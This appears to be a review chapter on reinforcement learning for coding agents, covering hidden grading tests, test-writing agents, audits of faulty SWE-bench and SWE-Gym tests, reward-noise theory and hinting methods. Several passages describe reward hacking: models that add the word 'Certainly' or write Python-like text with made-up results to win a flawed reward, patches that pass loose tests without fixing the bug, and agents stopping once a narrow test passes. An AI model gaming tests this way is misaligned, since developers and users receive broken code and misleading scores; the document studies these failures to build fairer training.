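The test agent sees the issue and the old code but never the repair agent's patch. It has up to five attempts to submit a test that fails on the old code, and the system then freezes the test. Meanwhile, the repair agent writes its first patch without a test. The system runs the frozen test on this patch and submits the patch if it passes. If the patch fails, the repair agent sees the test's output but not the test itself. It can revise the patch, or submit it anyway if it judges the test to be wrong. If the test agent never produced a valid test, the system submits the first patch.

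The resolved rates on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three repair runs, depended heavily on who wrote the test:

| Source of the test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The actual fail-to-pass tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The order matches the quality of the tests. GPT-5.6-sol's tests failed on the old code and passed on the reference fix for 87.8% of tasks, compared with 62.2% for the trained test agent and 22.2% for the untrained one. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that better tests cause better fixes, because within each column only the source of the test changes.

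Training did little to protect the repair agent from bad tests. It lost 3.7 points to them, and the untrained agent lost 3.9. During training, the repair agent had received feedback from one of the real fail-to-pass tests, so it had little reason to learn that a failing test might be wrong. Because of that feedback, the tests were not fully hidden during training, and the agent's gains aren't evidence for fully hiding them.

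The repair agent trained with test feedback learned to make better use of good tests. Tao and colleagues trained another repair agent without that feedback, then gave it tests from the trained test agent. Its resolved rate rose 1.6 points, from 68.7% to 70.3%. The agent trained with feedback gained 4.3 points from the same tests.

The repair agent's results also depended on how it was trained. It received a reward of 1.5 for a correct first patch and 1 for a patch that became correct only after revision. Without the bonus for a correct first patch, the share of tasks resolved by the first patch fell from 68.3% to 66.4%, and the final rate fell from 72.6% to 71.4%. The agent trained without the bonus may have relied on feedback to finish incomplete work. When the feedback in training came from generated tests instead of real ones, the final rate was 70.9%.

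The test agent needed to learn from examples before reinforcement learning could help it. Training on 5,000 runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised its success rate to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it further. Without the examples, its reward stayed low and erratic during reinforcement learning, probably because so many attempts received no reward that GRPO had little to compare. When the agent learned instead from GPT-5.6-sol runs that left out the model's reasoning, it reached only 35.4%, and reinforcement learning added less than a percentage point. The two sets of examples came from different models, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause of the weaker results.

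The agent's skill at writing tests also carried over unevenly to other languages. After training only on Python, it wrote tests that met the same standard for 66.7% of Rust tasks, 58.3% of C++ tasks, 26.1% of C tasks and 2.4% of Java tasks.

Even a strong model gained little from its own tests on harder tasks. With self-generated tests, GPT-5.6-sol rose from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Feedback from the real tests raised the Pro figure to 73.4%, so the agent was able to use better information. Tao and colleagues suggest that a single focused test covers too little of a Pro task. The median Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one in Verified.

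### Acting on what a test shows

An agent can also misuse a good test by treating it as the whole task. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave mini-SWE-agent bug-reproducing tests from three specialised generators in place of the ones it normally writes. Running on GPT-5.4, the agent resolved 74 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with its own tests, and 71, 71 and 73 with those from the three generators. Differences this small could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show whether tests are better than no tests, because the original agent was already writing its own.

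More surprisingly, the generated tests hardly helped even on tasks where they failed on the old code and passed on the reference fix. On those tasks, one of the three versions resolved one task fewer than the original agent, one resolved the same number, and one resolved two more. Guo and colleagues read the runs that had gone wrong and found that the agent often stopped as soon as the test passed. In one Django task, the admin pages showed Chinese text as escape codes in the editing form and on the read-only page. The generated test covered only the form. The agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted, leaving the escape codes on the read-only page.

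Their own system, SWE-Doctor, uses tests to investigate the bug. It first splits the issue into requirements and writes a test for each. Another agent then runs the tests in a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its values, and records where the fault seems to be and how it leads to the failure. The repair agent receives this record and the requirements, and is prompted to go through all the requirements before it submits.

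SWE-Doctor resolved an average of 75.7% of the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified across five models, compared with 73.7% for mini-SWE-agent. On the Python bugs in SWE-bench Pro, it resolved 59.4%, compared with 50.5%. SWE-Doctor also cost more to run, so some of the improvement may come from the extra work.

To measure what each part of the system contributed, the researchers removed or replaced parts and ran each version on 50 Pro tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. The full system resolved 56% of the tasks, and the plain agent resolved 44%. The system resolved 48% without the debugging step, and 46–48% with a standard test generator in place of the separate requirements. The eight-point difference between the full system and the version without debugging is only four tasks.

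The debugging step seemed to help most when the tests were wrong. On tasks where the generated tests failed even on the reference fix, the plain agent and the version without debugging each resolved 40.6%, while the full system resolved 53.1%. A test with the wrong expected result can still run the faulty code, and the debugger then shows what that code does.

An ordinary error message can sometimes serve the same purpose. Tao and colleagues describe a bug in Sphinx, a documentation generator, that split the type `dict(str, str)` at the comma. The agent's first patch changed an unrelated parser. The test output showed the text was still broken in the same way, and the agent traced the bug to the right parser and fixed it, but left the unnecessary first edit in place.

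Agents don't always respond to a failure this way, and in *FeatureArc* they usually dismissed their own failing tests. Even a good test can't improve a fix if the agent dismisses it, but the losses in Tao and colleagues' experiment show that following a bad test is harmful.

An agent can judge whether the code or the test is wrong by working out the expected result before running anything. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a system that makes the agent reason explicitly about the code at four stages. In a trial with MiniMax-M3 on a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks, the largest gain came from making the agent reason about inputs and expected outputs before it generated tests. The resolved rate was 61% without this step and 68% with it, and the agent wrote and ran tests in both versions.

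## When hidden tests reject correct fixes or accept wrong ones

Tests from a pull request often reject correct fixes or accept wrong ones when those fixes differ from the developers' own. Hiding the tests makes the wrongful rejections more harmful, because when a test requires a particular function name or error message, the agent has to guess what it could otherwise have read in the test.

One SWE-bench Verified task is to make pylint's diagram tool read Python type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, although the issue never mentions it. A correct fix without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test of its behaviour runs. Anyone who could read the test file's import line would know to add the function.

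OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents this task as an example of an unfair test. It also gives indirect evidence that knowing the missing detail can be enough to pass such a test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in a later version, which gave it the detail a visible test would have shown. In training, a reward from such a test would favour rollouts in which the model happens to recall the project's later history.

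### How often the tests are wrong

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI selected 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the implementation, as in the pylint case. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three issues with the same function, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

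The audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of all 500 tasks, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. After agents investigated, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Teams of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. SWE-bench Pro had these broken tasks even though its issue descriptions already include requirements written by people, so adding requirements doesn't guarantee a fair test.

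The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests are easy to overlook because they don't produce suspicious failures.

### The SWE-Gym audit

Zhang and colleagues carried out a larger audit, of the training tasks in SWE-Gym. They used two models with their coding agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted an error only if they could reproduce it by running code. Their search for tests that reject correct fixes worked as follows:

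1. Both models examine every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests and judge whether it could reject a correct fix. They see the issue, the relevant code and the reference fix, but not how often any model solves the task.
2. If either model flags an assertion, each model's agent writes an alternative fix that follows the issue but differs from the reference fix in the flagged detail.
3. The agents run the tests on these fixes. The task counts as flawed only if a flagged assertion rejects a fix that the model behind it considers a reasonable reading of the issue.
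4. If the models disagree or are unsure, each reviews the other's fix and they debate. These debates cleared 171 of 374 tasks.

The models judged the assertions of 2,001 tasks and found that 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one model upheld the other 128. About half of the verdicts involved behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth of them.

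Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative fix, but a model judges whether that fix is reasonable. To check the audit, two of the researchers labelled 105 items without seeing its verdicts. For 33 of 45 flagged assertions, both agreed that the issue and repository left the tested detail open. For 30 unflagged assertions, one researcher reached that conclusion three times and the other once. The audit therefore finds real faults but probably also flags some fair tests, so 55% may be too high. It seems to miss few faults, since a closer examination of 79 randomly chosen cleared tasks found only two more, one of them disputed.

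The errors were concentrated in the tasks that looked hardest, and a task that a model never solves is more likely to be unfair than merely difficult. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B eight times on each task. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, a problem that rewriting the issue could not fix. Among tasks it solved between one and seven times, the share was 20%. The gap remained when they counted only verdicts that both models upheld (68% and 13%). It also appeared in human annotators' labels from another study (61% and 21%).

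Zhang and colleagues also audited 1,854 different patches that had passed. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models classified it as incorrect and a script confirmed that it had broken something. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the reference fix, but a different output on the patch. By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were wrong. One patch to the data-analysis library pandas passed every test but ignored an argument called `into`.

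The true share of wrong patches may be higher, because the rule catches only damage to existing behaviour, not incomplete fixes, and another 37.3% of the patches remained undecided. In the human check of 15 patches classified as wrong, one researcher agreed on 10 and the other on 12. Wrong patches were common among both easy and hard tasks, so dropping the hardest tasks would not eliminate them.

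### What the wrong rewards reinforce

Another pandas task shows how an unfair test affects GRPO. The issue is a request to discourage passing JSON text directly to `read_json` and to recommend a `StringIO` object instead. It doesn't include a warning message, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact text, which begins "Passing literal json to 'read_json' is deprecated".

In one group of eight rollouts, every rollout added a warning. Two reproduced the required text and passed. Four others failed only this test. If those four were correct, the group's mean reward should have been 0.75 instead of 0.25:

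| Rollouts | Advantage from the hidden tests | Advantage if the four count as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two that matched the wording | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Four that failed only the wording test | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| The remaining two | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The update penalises four correct fixes exactly as much as the two faulty ones. It also triples the advantage of the two fixes that matched the wording. Since every rollout gave a warning, the reward mainly trains the model to reproduce one sentence from pandas.

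The right-hand column counts all four fixes as correct, which may be slightly optimistic. Across six groups on this task, 15 rollouts failed only the wording test, and 11 passed once Zhang and colleagues removed the check on the message.

In one task from Moto, a rollout had to do more than the issue described to earn the reward. The issue is a request to add pagination to a function that lists accounts, so that it returns a long list in pages. The hidden tests also require pagination in a second function, which the issue doesn't mention. Of 40 training rollouts, 30 failed only the test for the second function. The one rewarded rollout was the only one that changed that function.

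GRPO learns only from groups with mixed rewards, so flawed tasks affect training most when the model sometimes solves them. In the runs on original tasks, these sometimes-solved flawed tasks made up 16.6% of the tasks but supplied 19.5% of the mixed-reward groups. Flawed tasks that the model had never solved before training supplied only 0.9%. On 20 of the sometimes-solved flawed tasks, Zhang and colleagues could remove every disputed assertion and grade the failed rollouts again, and 30% of those rollouts then passed.

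### Training on audited tasks

To find out whether these errors affect the trained model, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks. The original set was a sample of SWE-Gym tasks with their issues and tests unchanged. The audited set had a similar mix of difficulty and came from SWE-Gym-Verified, the 1,087 tasks that remained after the audit. The third set tested a common shortcut, which is to drop tasks that the model never solves. The researchers replaced 77 such tasks in the original set with ones the model sometimes solved. The fourth set used the audited tasks with extra tests to reject wrong patches.

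The table shows the percentage of held-out benchmark tasks solved, averaged over three training runs for each set:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 | +1.4 |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 | +3.9 |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6 | 57.3 | +4.5 |

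Training on the audited set produced scores 2.4 points higher on Verified and 2.7 points higher on Pro than training on the original set. Individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when the researchers averaged the two benchmarks, every run on the audited set gained more than every run on the original. The result is encouraging, but three runs per set are too few to be conclusive.

On 100 separate development tasks, the model trained on the original set peaked at 52.5% after 30 training steps and fell to 48.0% after 80, while the model trained on the audited set ended at 53.0%. The gap was still small at step 40.

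Wrong rewards are one possible cause of the gap. Another is that the hardest tasks in the audited set were solvable, so the model could learn from them. Those tasks made up 6.9% of the groups with mixed rewards, compared with 2.6% for the hardest original tasks. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a changed issue, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of replacing bad tasks with good ones, not the effect of rewriting issues.

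Replacing the never-solved tasks did not produce the same gain, even though it gave GRPO more groups to learn from. A pass rate measures how often the model is rewarded, not whether the reward was right. After this filtering, flawed tasks still supplied 19.9% of the groups with mixed rewards. The filter's average was low partly because of one poor run. Without that run, its gain would be 2.3 points instead of 0.9, above the original set but still below the audited one.

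The Qwen Team tried a cheaper audit, described in *The Verification Horizon*, in which an agent inspects each task's repository and tests, then judges whether the issue is clear and whether the tests match it. Measured against human labels, the agent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91–95 for clarity and 75–81 for whether the tests match. It judged the match best when shown some examples and the reference fix.

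The Qwen Team also found that tasks the model never solved were more often low quality. Training an internal Qwen-Turbo model on the filtered tasks improved its results on SWE-bench Multilingual and Pro but not on Verified. These results fit the SWE-Gym findings. However, the filter evaluates whole tasks, so it can justify dropping a task but doesn't identify which assertion to repair.

A simpler audit that used only one model's initial ratings might catch most of what the SWE-Gym audit did. Claude's initial ratings agreed with the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's agreed on 95%. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the researchers accepted a task without running any alternative fixes if both models had cleared it. Nobody has yet trained a model on tasks selected by these ratings alone to see whether the gain remains.

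### Tests that accept wrong fixes

In the training collections that Liu and colleagues audited for Arctic-SWE, tests were more often too loose than too strict. They started with 17,861 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, all of which had passed the usual check on the reference fix. For each task, an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B wrote plausible but wrong patches and correct patches that differed from the reference fix, then ran both kinds through the program that computes the training reward.

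| Verdict on the task | Share |
|---|---|
| Tests accept a wrong patch | 30.0% |
| Tests reject a correct patch | 17.6% |
| Tests check something other than the issue | 5.0% |
| Reference fix does not fully resolve the issue | 5.2% |
| Accepted after a rewrite of the issue | 6.9% |
| Accepted unchanged | 35.1% |

The remaining 0.3% were failed rewrites and errors by the agent.

Some of the loose tests checked almost nothing. According to an issue in the image library Pillow, inverting a black-and-white image causes an error. The only test that decides the reward calls the function and ignores the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged earns the full reward. In amaranth, a tool for designing hardware, the issue was a request to rename a class. A patch that only added a second name for the class passed all 20 tests.

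These figures are compatible with the SWE-Gym audit because the two teams studied different collections and counted errors differently. Liu and colleagues gave each task a single label and counted a test as loose if their agent could find one wrong patch that passed. Zhang and colleagues counted wrong patches among those a model had produced.

How a collection is built also affects the balance. Scale-SWE used an agent to write each issue from the tests, so the issue usually mentions what the tests require. Only 11.8% of its accepted tasks needed a rewrite, compared with 26.6% in SWE-rebench. But an issue can describe the tests accurately even when they aren't thorough, and 35.5% of Scale-SWE's tasks had tests that were too loose, compared with 21.8% in SWE-rebench.

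Benchmark tests accept many wrong patches too. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that 30 leading agents had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They then had GPT-5 strengthen the tests. It first wrote tests for code near the fix that the existing tests didn't run. Then it wrote faulty versions of the fix that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Of 100 rejected patches they examined, 47 contained wrong logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem.

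However, some of the new tests were too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that in 53 the added tests required details specific to the reference fix, even though their system already had separate steps to find such tests and relax those that rejected equivalent fixes. They corrected the 53 by hand. Leaving these tasks out lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. A training team that used the uncorrected tests would have replaced some false positives with false negatives.

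Two studies disagree on whether stronger tests produce better models. Zhang and colleagues added 493 tests to 143 of their 512 audited tasks. The model trained with them scored 0.1 points lower on Verified and 1.1 points higher on Pro, both well within the variation between runs. Its reward on those 143 tasks was about 13 points lower, but regrading patches from the earlier runs with the new tests lowered their reward by about as much, so the model had barely adapted. In the two runs that the researchers could compare, it passed the new tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than a model that had never trained with them.

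Liu and colleagues found a gain from strengthening loose tests. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 tasks with loose tests and another on the same tasks after an agent had strengthened the tests. The copy trained with the stronger tests led at every step they compared. It solved 59.1% of Verified after 200 steps, while the other copy reached at most 55.5% in its first 350 steps. This gap is larger than the roughly two-point difference between repeated runs in their related experiments, but it comes from a single pair of runs.

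The studies may disagree because one strengthened a much larger share of its tests. Liu and colleagues started with tasks that all had loose tests, and strengthened nearly all of those tests. Zhang and colleagues changed about a quarter of their tests, and the new tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches. Neither study evaluated its trained models on held-out tasks with stronger tests. The benchmarks also accept wrong patches, so a model could have learned to write fewer wrong patches without scoring higher.

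### Random and systematic errors

The theory of noisy rewards helps explain when such errors matter. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse tests that make mistakes at random. Their central quantity is

J = (share of correct fixes that pass) − (share of wrong fixes that pass)

If tests pass 60% of correct fixes and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.4. This is also the difference in average reward between a correct fix and a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both, so the difference remains. The original version then divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, and the gap in average advantage becomes J/σ. If p is the share of wrong attempts at a task, it changes during training at the rate

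dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, wrong attempts become rarer. If J is negative, they take over. Random errors that leave J above zero slow learning down but don't change where it ends. Nothing changes if p is 1, because the model never produces a correct fix to reinforce.

Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the reward while training Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

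The formula uses the share of wrong patches that pass, but the 26% figure in SWE-Gym is the share of passing patches that were wrong, so it has to be converted first. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts pass and 13 of those are wrong. If all 50 failing attempts are also wrong, the tests have accepted 13 of 63 wrong attempts, or 21%, and J is 0.79, which makes the reward look quite reliable by this measure.

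But errors in software tests are not random. The pandas test rejects almost any wording except one, so a model can learn to satisfy it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such systematic errors with two small models that learned to add and subtract decimal numbers. They changed the reward program so that it made a particular mistake every time:

- When it rejected correct answers that used a certain formatting symbol, the models stopped using the symbol and then learned normally. The mistake only delayed them.
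- When it accepted answers close to the correct one, almost every attempt earned the reward by about step 50. The models stopped improving before they had learned to calculate accurately.
- When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", training also stalled, because the models could add the word and keep their existing skill.
- When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models wrote Python-like code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

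The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the reward program accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the models learned to produce the kind of wrong answer it accepted.

The finding that false negatives only cause delay may not apply to software tasks. The arithmetic models could avoid the forbidden symbol and still answer correctly, and the same change worked on every problem. A coding agent has no similar way around a test that requires an unstated function name, and learning one project's name doesn't help with another's. The SWE-Gym results look worse than a delay, since performance on the development tasks fell after step 30. But training lasted only 80 steps, so the model might have recovered with longer training.

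False positives did not cause a collapse in the SWE-Gym runs. On the tasks with added tests, those tests rejected about 19% of the passing patches throughout training on the audited set, so the model kept writing wrong patches that passed the loose tests at about the same rate. Perhaps each loose test accepted a different mistake, and the model found no trick that worked on all of them. A habit such as handling only the example in the issue could be more dangerous, because the resulting patches might pass loose tests in many projects.

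### Choosing a repair

| Fault | Repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The issue leaves out behaviour that users would notice | Add the requirement to the issue | It may reveal how to fix the bug |
| The test checks wording or structure that doesn't matter | Relax the test | It may accept wrong fixes |
| No fair change to the issue or test is possible | Drop the task | The collection shrinks |
| Wrong fixes pass | Add tests | They may reject correct fixes |

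A developer has to decide whether the issue or the test is at fault before choosing a repair. The agent in Liu and colleagues' audit first checks whether the reference fix resolves the issue, then whether the tests are fair, and only then whether the issue states everything the tests require. If the agent began by completing the issue, it would make every unreasonable test requirement an official part of the issue.

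**Adding a requirement** to the issue suits a task from cookiecutter, a tool that creates new projects from templates. The original issue asks the tool to keep existing files when a hook (a script that runs during project creation) fails. Two of the three fail-to-pass tests also require it to keep the files when a template contains an undefined variable. A fix that does only what the issue asks passes one test and gets no reward. The rewritten issue asks the tool to keep the files whenever project creation stops early.

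A requirement added to repair a task should state what the program must do without explaining how. Zhang and colleagues had two models check each repair for leaked solutions, then audited the repaired task again. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 succeeded. On 154 repaired tasks, the model's passes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight, while the average did not change on 92 unmodified tasks that the researchers measured again. A repair can still reveal part of the solution. In a task from DVC, a tool for managing data versions, the missing requirement was the name of a function that the test calls directly. Stating the name raised the model's passes from zero to seven out of eight, but it also told the agent where to make the fix.

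**Relaxing a test** is better when the detail doesn't matter. In a task from Microsoft's Azure Linux agent, the agent must add a missing option to the help text. The original `usage()` function prints this text, but the test requires the function to return it, so a correct fix that still prints the text gets no reward. Liu and colleagues rejected this task because their audit allowed changes only to issues. A developer who can edit the test could have it read the printed text instead. The pandas test could likewise check for the right type of warning without requiring an exact sentence. After any such change, the developer should confirm that the reference fix still passes and that the original code and some plausible wrong fixes still fail.

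**Dropping the task** makes sense when the test depends on a private function, contradicts the issue or gives different results on identical code. Zhang and colleagues removed 471 tasks because no change to the issue could repair them, and another 404 after attempted repairs failed. Dropping is simple, but it can remove most of the tasks in a collection. Liu and colleagues kept only 7,500 of their 21,099 candidates.

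They compared training on those 7,500 tasks with training on an equally large set of tasks, nearly all of them rejected. The accepted tasks produced a better model at all five comparison points. This shows that the audit separates useful tasks from less useful ones, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit of filtering for a developer whose unfiltered collection would contain both kinds.

**Adding tests** lets a developer keep tasks whose tests are too loose. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 4,909 of the 5,351 such tasks they found, and required every new check to follow from the issue or the project's established public behaviour. One task was to add folder searching to doccmd, a program that runs commands on code examples in documentation. A wrong patch looked only for files with two common extensions and ignored the user's settings, yet it passed the original tests. A new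 test sets a custom extension and checks that the program uses it.

New tests also need to pass correct fixes that differ from the reference fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reviews a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' code, and some changed a different part of the program. Zhang and colleagues kept a new test only if it accepted the reference fix and every collected passing patch they had not judged wrong. This rule left 81 tasks with known wrong patches but no new tests, most often because those tasks had no other passing patch to try. Liu and colleagues strengthened far more tasks because they required only that the reference fix pass and the original code fail. Their looser rule protects less against the problem that Yu and colleagues found in 53 tasks.

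### Errors that would remain if the agent could see the tests

Showing the tests would help most with missing names, messages and interfaces. The agent could add `get_annotation`, copy the pandas warning or make `usage()` return its text. It could also discover the two extra SymPy problems, though that would give it more work. The reward would no longer depend on a lucky guess, but training would still reward the agent for following the test even where the test departs from the issue.

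If a test contradicts the issue, an agent that could see the test would see the conflict but could earn the reward only by passing it. Tests with unstable results would still be unreliable. If the reference fix is incomplete, an equally incomplete fix by the agent would still pass.

Showing agents the tests would also leave loose tests in place and make them easier to exploit. An agent that read the Pillow test would see that it could pass without inverting the image. In the collections that Liu and colleagues audited, 24.5% of tasks either had tests that rejected correct patches or needed a requirement added to the issue. An agent that could see the tests might pass many of these tasks despite the faults. Another 30.0% had tests that accepted a wrong patch, and showing the tests would not fix those.

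## What hiding the tests costs in training, and ways to reduce the cost

Hiding the grading tests makes training less efficient in three ways. Fewer attempts succeed, so in more groups every rollout scores 0. Rollouts may also take longer, because the agent writes and runs its own checks. And the agent gets no official feedback on its progress until it submits, when it receives a single reward for a long series of actions.

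### Groups that teach nothing

Suppose each rollout of a task passes with probability p, independently of the others. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability that a group of G rollouts contains both passes and failures:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all pass and that all fail. For groups of eight, the formula gives:

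| Pass rate | Groups with mixed rewards | Rollouts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 30% | 94% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 99% | 8.1 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 99% | 8% | 104 |

Hiding the tests therefore hurts training most on hard tasks. If it lowers the pass rate from 5% to 1%, mixed groups, which are the useful ones, become about four times rarer. On an easy task it can even help, because a fall from 99% to 90% makes mixed groups seven times more common. In the earlier illustration of a medium task, the agent passed 75% of the time with the grading tests and 62.5% with only its own checks, so the share of mixed groups would rise from 90% to 98%.

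Larger groups don't reduce the compute needed to get a mixed group on a hard task. When p is small, the formula is close to G × p, so doubling the group size doubles the number of rollouts and roughly doubles the chance of a mixed group. At a pass rate of 1%, one success still takes about 100 rollouts, and a single rollout of a long task can take hours.

A measured pass rate of zero is also only an estimate. If the true pass rate on a task is 5%, all 32 attempts will fail about one time in five.

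### Hints that the developer later removes

Before training Code World Model with reinforcement learning, Meta's team ran at least 32 attempts at each software task. *CWM* reports that 6,900 tasks had at least one success and went into a main set, while the other 5,700 (45%) had none and went into a second set. Adding the hidden test to the prompt as a hint raised the second set's pass rate from 0% to about 30%.

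If every task had a pass rate of exactly 30%, about 94% of groups would have mixed rewards. The real share was probably lower, because an average of 30% can include tasks that the model still never solved.

At first, the hinted tasks made up only 4% of all training tasks, while software tasks as a whole made up 40%. After 14,125 training steps, the team removed the hints so that the model would learn to solve these tasks from scratch. From then on, the team sampled the hard tasks four times as often as the others when the agent had its special editing tools.

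While the hint is there, the agent can copy the test into a file and run it, as if the test were visible. It still practises finding the right file, editing it and submitting a clean patch, which should remain useful without the hint. But it gets little practice in deciding what to test, and it may learn to fit its code to the test. A hint can also hide that a task is unfair. The agent can solve the pylint task that requires `get_annotation` when it has the hint, but has to guess without it. *CWM* gives no pass rate for the hard tasks after the team removed the hints, so it doesn't show how much of the skill carried over.

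Xia and colleagues studied this problem in mathematics. They measure how strongly a successful attempt depends on a hint by comparing its probability under the two prompts:

ρ = log P(attempt, with hint) − log P(attempt, without hint)

If ρ is now the average over successful attempts, and p_h and p are the pass rates with and without the hint, then

p ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ)

If an agent passes 30% of the time with a hint, a reliance of 1 guarantees a pass rate of at least 11% without it, but a reliance of 5 guarantees only 0.2%. Reliance adds up over every word fragment in an attempt, and coding agents' attempts are very long, so the guarantee will often be almost useless for them. Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the attempt's length, which lets them compare hints but no longer guarantees a minimum pass rate.

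They trained a second model to write hints for problems on which all eight attempts had failed. When they rewarded it only for producing mixed groups, in which some attempts succeed and others fail, the solver relied on hints more and more. When they also rewarded low reliance, the hints became shorter and more general. On one geometry problem, 13% of attempts succeeded with an 18-word hint from this second version to express the answer through a parameter and then eliminate it. With a 108-word hint from the first version, which set up the equations, 38% succeeded. At those rates, 67% and 98% of groups of eight would be mixed, so the vaguer hint keeps most of the training signal.

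The vaguer hints also led to better results. Without hints at test time, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 41.1% on mathematics benchmarks after ordinary GRPO, 42.7% after training with hints chosen only for mixed groups, and 44.2% after training with the low-reliance hints. However, the method took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long per training step.

Training on hints can also make a model worse at solving tasks without them. *ADHint* (2025) describes a run in which rewards on hinted attempts kept rising while rewards on unhinted ones collapsed. Developers who watch only the average reward could miss this, so they should track the two separately. Hints are unnecessary on tasks that already produce mixed rewards, so *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a small trial group to find the tasks that need them.

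### Help after a failed attempt

A developer can also wait until the agent fails and then base the help on what went wrong. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 817 software tasks. After a failed attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the issue, the reference fix and the error output to write a short plan, an explanation of the error and a pointer to the code that needed changing. The agent then started again with this guidance.

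The guidance raised the average number of successful attempts from 138 to 165, or from 16.9% to 20.3% of the tasks. Da and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on pairs of attempts at the same task, making the passing attempt more likely relative to the failing one. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it resolved rose from 9.4% to 22.4%. The model reached 19.8% when trained without the guided attempts.

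Most of the gain therefore came without guidance. Guidance added 2.6 points, less than the uncertainty of about 3.5 points that Da and colleagues give for each score. The researchers had also removed the steps for writing and running tests to save compute. The agent only located and edited code, so the experiment did not measure how guidance affects checking.

How the model learns from guided attempts also matters. In a separate trial, Da and colleagues trained the model to imitate successful attempts. Adding guided attempts lowered its score from 20.8% to 16.8%, probably because the model had come to depend on the guidance.

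Starting again also repeats work that the failed attempt had done correctly, such as installing packages and finding the bug. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's files and conversation after every turn so that a new attempt can continue from any of these points. Each group begins with two full rollouts. If both fail, the same model reads the hidden tests' feedback, chooses points worth returning to and writes a new next action for each. The agent then continues without further help. Three continuations from each rollout bring the group to eight attempts.

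This reduced the average training step from 3.77 hours to 2.28. The trained model, Qwen3.8-27B, also did better than with ordinary GRPO:

| Benchmark | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2, hard tasks | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

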